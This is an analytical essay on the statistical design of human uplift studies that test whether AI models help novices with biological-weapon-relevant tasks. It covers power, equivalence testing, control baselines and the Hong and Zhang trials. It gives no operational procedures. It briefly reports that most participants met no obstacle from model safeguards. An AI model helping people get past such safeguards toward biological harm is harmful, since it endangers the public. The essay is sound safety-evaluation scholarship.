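Safety researchers care mainly about the upper limit on uplift, so they can run an equivalence test in one direction only. If the model truly makes no difference, the same sample-size formula applies, with the margin (the largest uplift they would accept) in place of d. A study with 25 people per group can reliably exclude only uplifts of 0.7 standard deviations or more. A sample too small to reliably detect an effect of a given size is also too small to reliably rule it out. Excluding an uplift of 0.2 would take about 310 people per group, or about 1,240 per group if the true uplift were 0.1 instead of zero.

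The other drawback is that somebody has to choose the margin before seeing the data. A test against a margin chosen afterwards shows little, because a developer could always pick one just above the upper limit of its own results. Choosing in advance means stating publicly how much uplift is acceptable, and OpenAI found no agreed basis for such a figure. This may be uncomfortable, but a developer that calls a model's uplift "mild" or "not meaningful" has already judged how much is acceptable without stating the amount.

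Researchers can also aim for a precise estimate of the effect instead of testing a hypothesis. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that estimating an effect to within 0.2 standard deviations takes 193 people per group. With 25 per group, the margin of error is about 0.55 standard deviations either way. Reporting this margin doesn't increase a study's power, but it lets readers see which effect sizes the study can't rule out.

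Bayesian analysis is more useful because it estimates the probability that the uplift exceeds a given size. The drawback is that it requires a prior, a statement of what researchers believed before the study. Suppose a study with 25 people per group finds an uplift of 0.4 standard deviations, which isn't significant. Someone who had thought the effect was probably within 0.5 standard deviations of zero would now put the chance of an uplift above 0.2 at 66%. A sceptic who had expected it to be within 0.2 of zero would put the chance at 34%, and a pessimist who had expected an uplift of about 0.5, give or take 0.5, would put it at 82%. Each prior is a normal distribution with the stated range as its standard deviation. If a study with 400 people per group had found the same uplift, all three would put the chance at about 99% or higher.

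So with 25 people per group, the answer still depends heavily on the prior. This fairly reflects how little the data show, but it also lets a developer reach the conclusion it wants by using a prior that favours it. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating several priors in advance and reporting the result under each. Bayesian methods also help when a study has many tasks. In his reply to Lakens, Gelman prefers a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together, to a correction for multiple comparisons. The model moves an extreme result on one task towards the average of the others, which limits exaggeration without requiring a very large effect on each task.

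A third option is to keep the ordinary test but change the threshold. The usual combination of a 5% threshold and 80% power allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. As Naqvi and colleagues explain, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed this combination as a default for behavioural research because he considered a false alarm about four times as serious as a miss. OpenAI thinks a miss may be the more serious error in safety testing, which would reverse the ratio.

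Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates requires no extra participants, because the formula depends on the sum of z_α and z_β, which stays the same. With 25 people per group and a one-sided threshold of 20%, a study would detect an effect of 0.70 standard deviations 95% of the time. At 80% power with the same threshold, the minimum detectable effect would fall to 0.48 standard deviations.

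At a 20% significance threshold, one harmless model in five would set off a false alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. Carter and Woolson defend looser thresholds in early medical trials because a false positive there only leads to another trial. The same argument applies to a tripwire like OpenAI's, where a false alarm would lead to a larger follow-up study. A 20% threshold would be much harder to defend if an alarm automatically delayed a release by months. It also makes sense only with one or very few endpoints, because 50 independent tests at this threshold would almost certainly produce a false alarm.

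This looks like the best option for a small study used as a first screen, but it cannot support the claim that a model is safe. Researchers need an equivalence test and several hundred participants to support that claim.

### Did more participants solve the problem?

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a larger sample is enough. It had 527 participants (though the published group sizes add up to 531) and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues found none among the 139 people who worked on biology and described biology as the domain of least concern. They report neither a power calculation nor the number of tests they corrected for, but we can estimate the study's power from its design.

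In biology, 49 people wrote plans from scratch with the model and 90 did so with only a search engine. Comparing these groups is about as precise as comparing two groups of 63. The comparison of first-day plans with their second-day revisions involved 45 people.

To count as material, an uplift on any one metric had to pass two hurdles in both comparisons. It had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and the gain had to be at least 10% of the metric's range. (By that standard, the 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would have fallen just short.)

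Correcting for multiple comparisons cancels much of the benefit of the larger sample. Without the correction, the comparison of plans written from scratch could detect an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. But specialists graded each biology plan on 29 metrics, five for each of its five stages and four for the whole plan. If Gupta and colleagues corrected for all 29, the minimum detectable effect on any one metric rises to about 0.7 standard deviations, which a study with 25 people per group can detect with a single one-sided test.

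The 10% rule usefully excludes trivial gains that are statistically significant only because a study is very large. However, the rule applies to the observed gain, which varies by chance. If the true gain is exactly 10% of the range, the observed gain will fall below 10% about half the time, however many participants the study has. A study can reliably show that a model passes the threshold only if the model's true gain is well above 10%.

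Requiring success in both comparisons lowers power further. If each has 80% power and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the same figure for medical trials with two required endpoints. To bring the joint power back to 80% for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, researchers need 83 people per group instead of 64, according to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*. Amazon's two comparisons are not fully independent, because both use the first-day plans of the same 45 people. If scores on the two days had a correlation of 0.5, this overlap would raise the joint power only to about 66%.

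Together, these conditions make a substantial effect easy to miss. Suppose the model improved every aspect of a biology plan by half a standard deviation, both from scratch and in revision. With a correction for 29 metrics, any given metric would have had roughly a one in five chance of being significant in both comparisons, even before applying the 10% rule. Only one metric had to pass, so the chance that at least one did was higher, but how much higher depends on how strongly the metrics are correlated.

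Other ways of combining two comparisons lose less power than requiring both to be significant. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* (Dickson, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that testing the average effect across two outcomes had more power than requiring significance on each, when the treatment affected both equally. In the example above, where each comparison has 80% power, the paper's formula gives the averaged test a power of about 95%. But averaging can hide a dangerous effect if the model helps with one kind of work and hinders the other, as happened in at least one of Amazon's four domains. The alternative is to treat a significant result on either comparison as a warning, with the significance threshold halved because there are two chances of a false positive. That rule would have about 90% power, and would also detect a model that helps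 with only one kind of work.

An either-or rule seems right for safety, because an attacker needs only one kind of help. In the chemical domain, the model improved existing plans on operational measures but gave no technical uplift, and under the joint rule this counted as no material uplift. Requiring both comparisons makes sense if the main worry is a false alarm. Dickson and colleagues point out that such rules lower the false-alarm rate far below the usual level. For two independent comparisons, it would be about 1 in 1,600, even without the Bonferroni correction.

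Before declaring uplift overall, Gupta and colleagues also required, among other criteria, that specialists rate the assisted plans as likely enough to succeed, judged against the record of real plots. In biology, they set the threshold for mass casualties at 4%. None of 89 known biological plots had caused 100 or more casualties, so they used the four plots with at least ten casualties as an upper bound. (The formula for zero successes gives a similar limit, 3.3%.) Technical specialists put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and operational specialists put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which left biology below the threshold, but the higher figure or the average of the two would have put it above.

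Participants who revised their plans with the model had four more hours to work on them, and nobody revised a plan without the model. The extra time alone would probably have improved the plans somewhat, so this comparison probably overstates what the model contributed. Biology still did not meet the criteria, which makes the result more reassuring. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against this model having greatly improved both the writing of biology plans from scratch and their revision. It is weak evidence against a moderate improvement, or against a large one in only one of the two tasks.

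More participants give a study more power, but researchers can lose most of the added power by testing more metrics and conditions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 novices, also ended up with less power than planned (the reasons are in *Do results on paper hold in the laboratory?*).

The strict rule also matters when a model that failed is retested. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the criteria in follow-up testing after Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse. The safeguards may well have worked, but the strict rule also makes a retest easy to pass. Exaggeration makes it easier still, because a metric that had only just exceeded the criteria would probably score lower in a retest even if the safeguards had done nothing. An equivalence test would reverse the burden of proof, so that the model would pass only if the retest data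 excluded an uplift above the margin.

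## What should access to a model be compared with?

The size of a measured uplift depends on the control group as much as on the model. Researchers want to compare what people achieve with the model to what the same people would have achieved without it, using the other resources available to them. They can't observe this counterfactual directly, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so they estimate it from a control group. The resources they allow that group set the baseline for measuring uplift.

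*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the same 16 interviews, reports that these choices vary widely. Some researchers allow the control group only basic internet search, while others give it human experts or other software. One practitioner mentioned studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so its measured benefit depends on whether the control group keeps autocomplete.

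### Three baselines

Researchers studying biological risk mostly choose among three baselines. If the control group has no AI, the study measures what the model adds beyond books and websites. If the control group can use AI that is already public, the study measures what releasing one more model would add. If the control group uses the developer's previous model, the study measures what changed between versions, which helps the developer decide whether its last safety assessment is still valid.

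A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 5% of people complete a task with the internet alone, and 12% complete it with either the best public chatbot or a new model. The new model multiplies the success rate by 2.4 compared with the internet alone, but does not improve on the public chatbot.

OpenAI, RAND, Amazon, and Hong and colleagues all compared access to a model with access to the internet alone. So did Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who tested 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. None of these studies shows what a new release would add to the AI already available to the public.

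Developers' definitions are less uniform. Gupta and colleagues quote Meta's safety framework, which uses "textbooks, internet, existing AI" as its baseline. In the same paper, Amazon defines its own baseline as publicly available research and tools, such as search engines, open literature and community forums. Public chatbots surely fit that definition too, but Amazon's control group had only a search engine. By its own definition, Amazon may have overstated the uplift it found for radiological weapons.

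### Keeping AI out of the control group

Participants in an uplift study can open a chatbot even when the rules forbid it, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug unless the researchers give it to them. For this reason, one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating. Participants can also break the rules by accident, because search engines now show AI answers above their results.

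OpenAI banned AI tools, watched the experts' screens, had the experts work at a secure site and took away their phones. The students, many of whom used language models daily, were not monitored in person. Cheating was therefore more likely among them, and it may have contributed to their smaller measured gain.

Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged all use of the study's own AI platform. They could not rule out the use of other chatbots. But most participants on the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, and they had little reason to cheat because they got no bonus for correct answers.

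The scores also limit how much cheating there could have been in the control group. On a virology test, the control group scored 5.1% on average, and people with models scored 27.7%. If cheated answers scored as well as the model group's and all other answers scored zero, cheating on about 18% of answers would explain the control group's entire score. The true share was presumably lower, since some people will have answered correctly without AI.

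Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block AI tools, including search summaries, on the laptops they supplied. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants still reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. However, participants went home every day during the eight weeks, and the researchers had only these self-reports to tell them whether participants used AI there. Gupta and colleagues describe their control group's tool as a "traditional search engine" but do not explain how they kept AI-written answers out of it.

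If leakage gives a share *c* of the control group the same help from AI as the model group, the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by 1 − *c*. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it. If a tenth of the control group uses AI anyway, that group's success rate rises to 22%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 18. Researchers then need about 23% more participants to detect it, or 78% more if a quarter of the control group uses AI.

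Leakage distorts ratios most when success without AI is rare. If 1% of people complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI, the true ratio is 20. If a tenth of the control group cheats by using AI, the measured ratio falls to about 7. Hong and colleagues reported cheating by about 5% of the control group, and only in some sessions. The distortion at that level would be much smaller than the trial's statistical uncertainty.

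Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI and researchers can exclude their data. Excluding these participants can create a new bias, because the people who cheat may be those who were stuck or those who are best at using AI. It seems safer to report the results both with and without these participants, as Hong and colleagues did.

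Strict rules can also make the control group unrealistically weak. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post in them, so nobody in either group could ask another person for help. This probably hurt the control group more, because the other group could ask a model. A real novice might be able to ask someone, in which case the trial would overstate the uplift.

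### Marginal risk

The case for comparing a model with what is already available came out of a debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In a policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged readers to think about the "marginal risk" of these models relative to closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then turned the idea into a method. Their paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models relative to existing technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point.

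Their method has six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security. Researchers identify the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. They then present evidence of additional risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. An uplift study contributes mainly to the evidence of additional risk and provides little information about defences. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They stressed that the gaps made these analyses insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not make them wrong.

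On biology, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that a model might only repeat information that is already on the internet. They cited the RAND and OpenAI studies as finding that models did not significantly increase access to it. Neither study found a statistically significant increase, but neither was large enough to show that the increase was small. Asking for evidence of marginal risk puts the burden of proof on people who suspect a danger, and a small study will often fail to meet that burden even when the danger is real.

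Later authors have mostly accepted the idea but pointed out gaps. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the method lists steps but sets no exact criteria for judging the outcome. Two researchers could follow all six steps and still disagree about whether doubling the success rate matters.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also weigh openness against its marginal risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI. But they argue that the developer of an open-weight model should respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than the developer of a closed model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

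### A baseline that moves

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called another difficulty a "boiling frog" problem. As public AI improves, so does the baseline, and a series of small steps can hide a large overall change. The table gives an invented example of a developer releasing three models in succession. Its last column uses a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

| | Success rate | Ratio to the row above | Ratio to no AI | People per group needed to detect the step |
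|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | – | – |
| First model | 8% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1,060 |
| Second model | 12% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 880 |
| Third model | 18% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 550 |

Each model raises the success rate to only about 1.5 times the previous rate, but people with the third model succeed 3.6 times as often as people without AI. A developer that added safeguards only when a model doubled its predecessor's success rate would not add them for any of these models.

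Small studies make this problem worse. Detecting the difference between the third model and no AI takes only about 90 people per group, far fewer than detecting the difference at any single step. If the developer instead ran a study of that size at each step, there would be a roughly 60% chance that all three found no significant difference. The developer could then truthfully report three null results even though the success rate had more than tripled.

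Keeping a control group without AI avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes less realistic as people stop working without AI. Paskov and colleagues report that some practitioners want standard sets of permitted tools, so that results from different years can be compared. Researchers could also include two control groups, one without AI and one with the best public AI. This would show both the model's total effect and how much it adds to what public AI already provides, but it would require more participants.

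### Should a developer answer for the step or the total?

The main argument for using the step is that a developer controls only its own release. If people can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding another one protects nobody. Using the total would also hold the latest developer responsible for what earlier models contributed. In the example, a new model no better than the third would still appear to multiply success by 3.6.

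However, developers created the AI that now serves as the baseline. One company could release all three models in the example, using each to justify the next. Competitors could do the same with each other's products, so that every release looked acceptable while the danger grew. An attacker also benefits from the total uplift, and governments need to know its size to plan defences.

The argument for comparing a new model with existing AI is only as strong as the claim that existing AI will remain available. A developer can retire a closed model or strengthen its safeguards, so the developer's own previous model is a poor justification for releasing a more capable one. Open-weight models are a firmer baseline because nobody can withdraw them. Public closed models are still relevant to the comparison because safeguards don't always prevent misuse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6%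 of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

The strength of this baseline depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If open-weight models had matched the second model in the example when the third came out, the third would add 6 points to the baseline, multiplying it by 1.5. If they had matched only the first, the third would add 10 points, multiplying the baseline by 2.25.

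Tse and colleagues write that the capabilities of open-weight models "increasingly sit at the frontier". This general description suggests a short lag, but it doesn't measure how much these models help novices with biology. Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A lone novice may therefore have to use a weaker model, unless someone else hosts a better one. Researchers could measure the relevant lag by giving one group the best open-weight model a novice could realistically use.

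It seems best to base the strength of safeguards on the total, because it reflects what an attacker can do, and to use the step when judging whether withholding a particular model would help. The step is relevant to that judgment only if the developer measures it against AI that will remain available.

### Ratios and differences

Ratios and differences can rank two results in opposite orders. Raising the success rate from 1% to 4% quadruples it but adds only 3 percentage points, whereas raising it from 40% to 55% adds 15 points but multiplies it by less than 1.4.

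If completing the task is itself the harmful outcome, the difference between success rates with and without the model matters more than their ratio. Among 1,000 people who attempt each task, the model adds 30 successes in the first case and 150 in the second. But if an attacker has to complete several tasks, the ratio matters more, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker needs to complete both of these tasks, and success at one does not affect the other. Without a model, 0.4% of people would complete both. This would rise to 0.55% if a model helped only with the easier task, and to 1.6% if it helped only with the harder one.

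The better the control group does, the lower the highest possible ratio between the two groups' success rates. If 40% of the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5 even if everyone with the model succeeds. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of control participants completed a cell culture task, so the highest possible ratio was 1.8, and a threshold that required success rates to double could not have been met. For such tasks, it helps to compare failure rates. Failures in this task were 30% less common in the model group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

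When success is rare, measuring uplift as a difference in percentage points can hide important changes. Amazon's 10% rule requires a gain of 10 percentage points in the estimated probability of mass casualties, although the level of concern in biology was only 4%. A model could raise the estimate from 1% to 9%, more than twice the level of concern, and the increase would not count as material uplift on that metric.

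Some researchers report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates differ more when success is common. For a rise from 40% to 55%, the odds ratio is 1.8 but the ratio of success rates is 1.4. Readers can calculate these measures if researchers report both success rates.

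### What if the information is already online?

OpenAI found that much dangerous information is already online, which might suggest that a model adds little, because the control group can find the same material.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in one long virology task, for which they gave participants the scientific paper that described the underlying method. The control group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which a model might have helped with. The evidence is limited because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

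People may not be able to find information that is online, or recognise and use it when they do. Zhang and colleagues' control participants could search the internet but were only about 5% accurate across all tasks. A model may therefore provide uplift even when its answers are already online.

OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the rarity of bioterrorism. It thought that access to laboratories and practical expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information. Kapoor and colleagues also suggested that information might not be a major barrier. (Attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out.)

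If the main obstacle to an attack is practical, a model could greatly improve people's written answers without making an attack much more likely. A model that helped novices carry out laboratory work could be more dangerous, even if every fact it gave them was already public. The main obstacle could also change. For example, OpenAI said the spread of cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could make online information easier to act on.

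## Do results on paper hold in the laboratory?

The evidence so far suggests that results on paper hold only in part in the laboratory. In February 2026, two research teams published studies of novices using AI models. Zhang and colleagues gave novices tasks they could complete at a computer, and access to models more than tripled their accuracy. Hong and colleagues tested novices in a physical laboratory, where about as many completed the main sequence of tasks without a model as with one. Both teams offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference.

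### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks. Six consisted of questions, mostly multiple choice, and the other two involved programming and experimental design. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each.

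The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Judging by the number of people assigned to each task, the ten non-scientists among the 57 participants made nearly 400 of the roughly 450 attempts. Because they answered so many questions, the estimate is precise for these ten people, but it is weak evidence of how other novices would do. Some participants also had experience of testing language models or writing prompts. The longer tasks had about 15 people each. On one of the programming tasks, people with models scored 78% on average and people without them scored 17%, while on another nobody in either group scored above zero.

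Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, against 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, against 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a test of basic molecular biology techniques, 32.5% to 25.3%. These comparisons favor the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use models.

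The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult several models. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research skills, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people relied on the models too little. Most tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

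The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that the novices improved on what the models could do alone, because a few participants found questions from the collection online.

All of this work took place on a screen. In a summary of the study, Scale Labs points out that people would still have to put what they learned into practice.

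### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do that. Their organisation, the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from biological fields. They averaged about 115 on a non-verbal reasoning test with a norm of 100. The results therefore apply to able students who are new to laboratory work, and less clearly to the general public.

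An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants in each shift, morning and afternoon, to a control group or a model group, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check the draw. In total, the control group had 76 people and the model group had 77. The model group used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

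The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers with no role in the assessment collected them. The team then mixed the samples from both groups before testing them. Success mostly depended on physical measurements, such as the proportion of cells still alive, so a model could not raise anyone's score by making an answer longer or better written.

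The primary outcome, registered before the trial began, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also measured small volumes of liquid as a warm-up task and measured RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, as a final task.

| | Control group | Model group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
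|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without models and four with them (p = 0.76). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

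Cell culture came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

That last result deserves some caution because it leaves people out after random assignment, although almost equal numbers dropped out of each group. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests and did not correct for several secondary outcomes. A Bonferroni correction for the four prespecified individual tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which the cell culture result would not meet. Still, cell culture is the best evidence in the trial that models helped, because the success rates, the timing and the number of attempts all differed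 in the same direction.

### Why the trial had so little power

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, which required about 75 people per group. They recruited enough people, but far fewer succeeded than expected.

The 18.8% came from separate assumptions about each task. The team expected 53% of the control group to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. The first assumption was close, since 55.3% succeeded at cell culture, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Because people had to complete all three tasks, these errors compounded. Expert advice and pilot tests had led the team to think the work was easier than it was, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic.

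After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the control group's actual success rate, they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The control group had five successes, so the model group would have needed 13, or about two and a half times the control group's success rate, for a significant result. The team would have needed about 270 people per group to have 90% power to detect the ratio they had planned for, which was a little over 2.

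Hong and colleagues changed several rules during the study. They replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, and lowered the yield that counted as success in virus production because the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They made these changes before learning who was in which group, so the changes are unlikely to have favoured either group.

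### What the result rules out

The trial excludes some large effects. The model group's success rate on the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9 points. This rules out a gain anywhere near the 21.6 points the team had planned for. But the planned gain also amounted to a risk ratio of 2.15, which the trial can't rule out because its interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

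In an equivalence test, the data could support the claim that these models less than tripled novices' chances of completing the sequence, but not that they less than doubled them. Nobody had set either margin in advance. Whether a doubling from about 7% would matter depends on how many people try and what else they need, so the trial alone can't show that the remaining uncertainty is harmless.

Hong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is fair if "substantially" means threefold. Active Site was also careful, writing in its public summary that the data gave some confidence that there was no large effect but that a precise answer would take a larger sample.

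The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the team had simplified some of the work, especially the cloning. Participants also completed each task separately and did not have to use the product of one in the next. On the other hand, they had only 156 hours and could not study at home. A determined person could take much longer and might finish work that participants had only begun.

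### How far to trust the later analyses

Because the main comparison was uninformative, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian multilevel model, which estimates the effects together and allows for differences in skill between participants. They designed this analysis after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI models help at all is about 86%.

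The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35), even though slightly fewer people completed that sequence with models than without. This is because the analysis relies mainly on the individual tasks, where there were many more successes. Active Site's summary uses this range, rounded to 0.69 to 2.4, as its best estimate of uplift. The range depends on the later analysis, and the comparison planned in advance gives a wider one, 0.24 to 2.62.

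Combining tasks is sensible, but the tasks were less independent than assumed in the analysis. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and 53 people in the model group and 42 in the control group qualified. Of these, 14 (26%) in the model group and 9 (21%) in the control group produced the virus. The ratio of these rates is about 1.2, compared with 1.54 for the full groups. Part of the apparent benefit in virus production may therefore be the cell culture result counted again.

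Five tasks are also a small sample for predicting the effect on a sixth. The prediction depends on how much the effect varies between tasks. That variation is hard to estimate from five examples, so the estimate depends partly on the starting assumptions. The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. If a model improved success by that factor on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. Hong and colleagues describe their upper limit of 2.6 as a limit on the average uplift per task, so it does not apply to a whole project.

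The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people in the model group than in the comparison group reached 21 of these steps, all but the final step of the cloning task. (The count is 16 of 17 in Active Site's summary.) This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early advantage is counted repeatedly. Participants also passed the first step of each task just by reporting that they had started.

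The model group did better on three of the four intermediate goals that the team had registered in advance and virtually the same on the fourth, but none of the differences was statistically significant. An analysis of how far people got in each task put the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

A modest benefit is therefore the most likely interpretation and agrees with the cell culture results, but it is much less certain than the agreement across tasks and steps suggests. These analyses are most useful for deciding what the next trial should measure. If a team registered progress through the steps as its main endpoint, it would learn something from every participant, including the large majority who never finish.

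### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees without laboratory experience spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's model o1.

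On the first attempt, one person completed the work without the model and three completed it with the model. After a second attempt, the totals were three without it and four with it. A laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from two people in the control group and three in the model group.

These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If the model had made no difference, the group using it would still have had at least two more first-attempt successes than the control group about a quarter of the time. With one success in the control group, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for a one-sided test to be significant. Specialists also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect. The researchers presented the study as a pilot and said that it lacked the statistical power to produce significant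 results.

Their advice on choosing tasks is more useful. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. But a task can also be too hard. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, almost nobody in either group completed the core sequence, so researchers learned little from comparing them. A task that difficult is informative only if the model helps a lot. If the model helps less, researchers learn more from a task that perhaps a third or half of the control group can complete.

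The pilot team also suggests dividing the work into parts so that participants who fail one can still attempt the next. Hong and colleagues did this for some tasks but not for virus production. If they had given cells to everyone who failed at cell culture, they could have measured the models' effect on each task separately.

### Why did models help less in the laboratory?

The gap between the two February studies is probably real, although chance could explain part of it and its size is very uncertain. Expressed as an odds ratio, the main laboratory result was about 0.8, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3, compared with 4.16 for the computer tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies' intervals overlap slightly, but if the true effects were the same, a difference this large would arise only about 2% of the time. The odds ratio for cell culture, about 1.8, was also lower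 than 4.16.

The most common explanation is tacit knowledge. People learn to handle cells without contaminating them, or to see whether they look healthy, largely by watching and practising, and written advice may not substitute well for that. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The Los Alamos team also found that an earlier version of its set-up, in which people could show the model their work on video, repeatedly produced instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

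But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Cell culture depends heavily on such skills, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and the evidence that models helped was clearest there. In cloning, people had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials before they started. That takes mostly knowledge and reasoning, which should suit a language model, yet models did not raise the success rate. In the chat logs, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates.

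This is also a problem for *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary that concludes from the two studies that AI is breaking down the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That may be true overall, but one of the main obstacles in the cloning task was cognitive, and these models did not remove it.

Another possibility is that the models could have helped more if people had used them better. On the computer tasks, the models often outscored the people using them, which is direct evidence of this. In the laboratory, some participants barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though the true share may be lower because the logs did not cover images sent to Claude. All participants had received only four hours of general training in using models.

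Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether heavier users did better at cell culture. They found no significant relationship between success and the amount of text exchanged or the number of images uploaded. However, people who were struggling probably asked for more help, which could hide a real benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. For the amount of text, the data are compatible with a typical increase in use doing anything from lowering the odds of success by almost a third to multiplying them by 2.7. To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to assign it at random.

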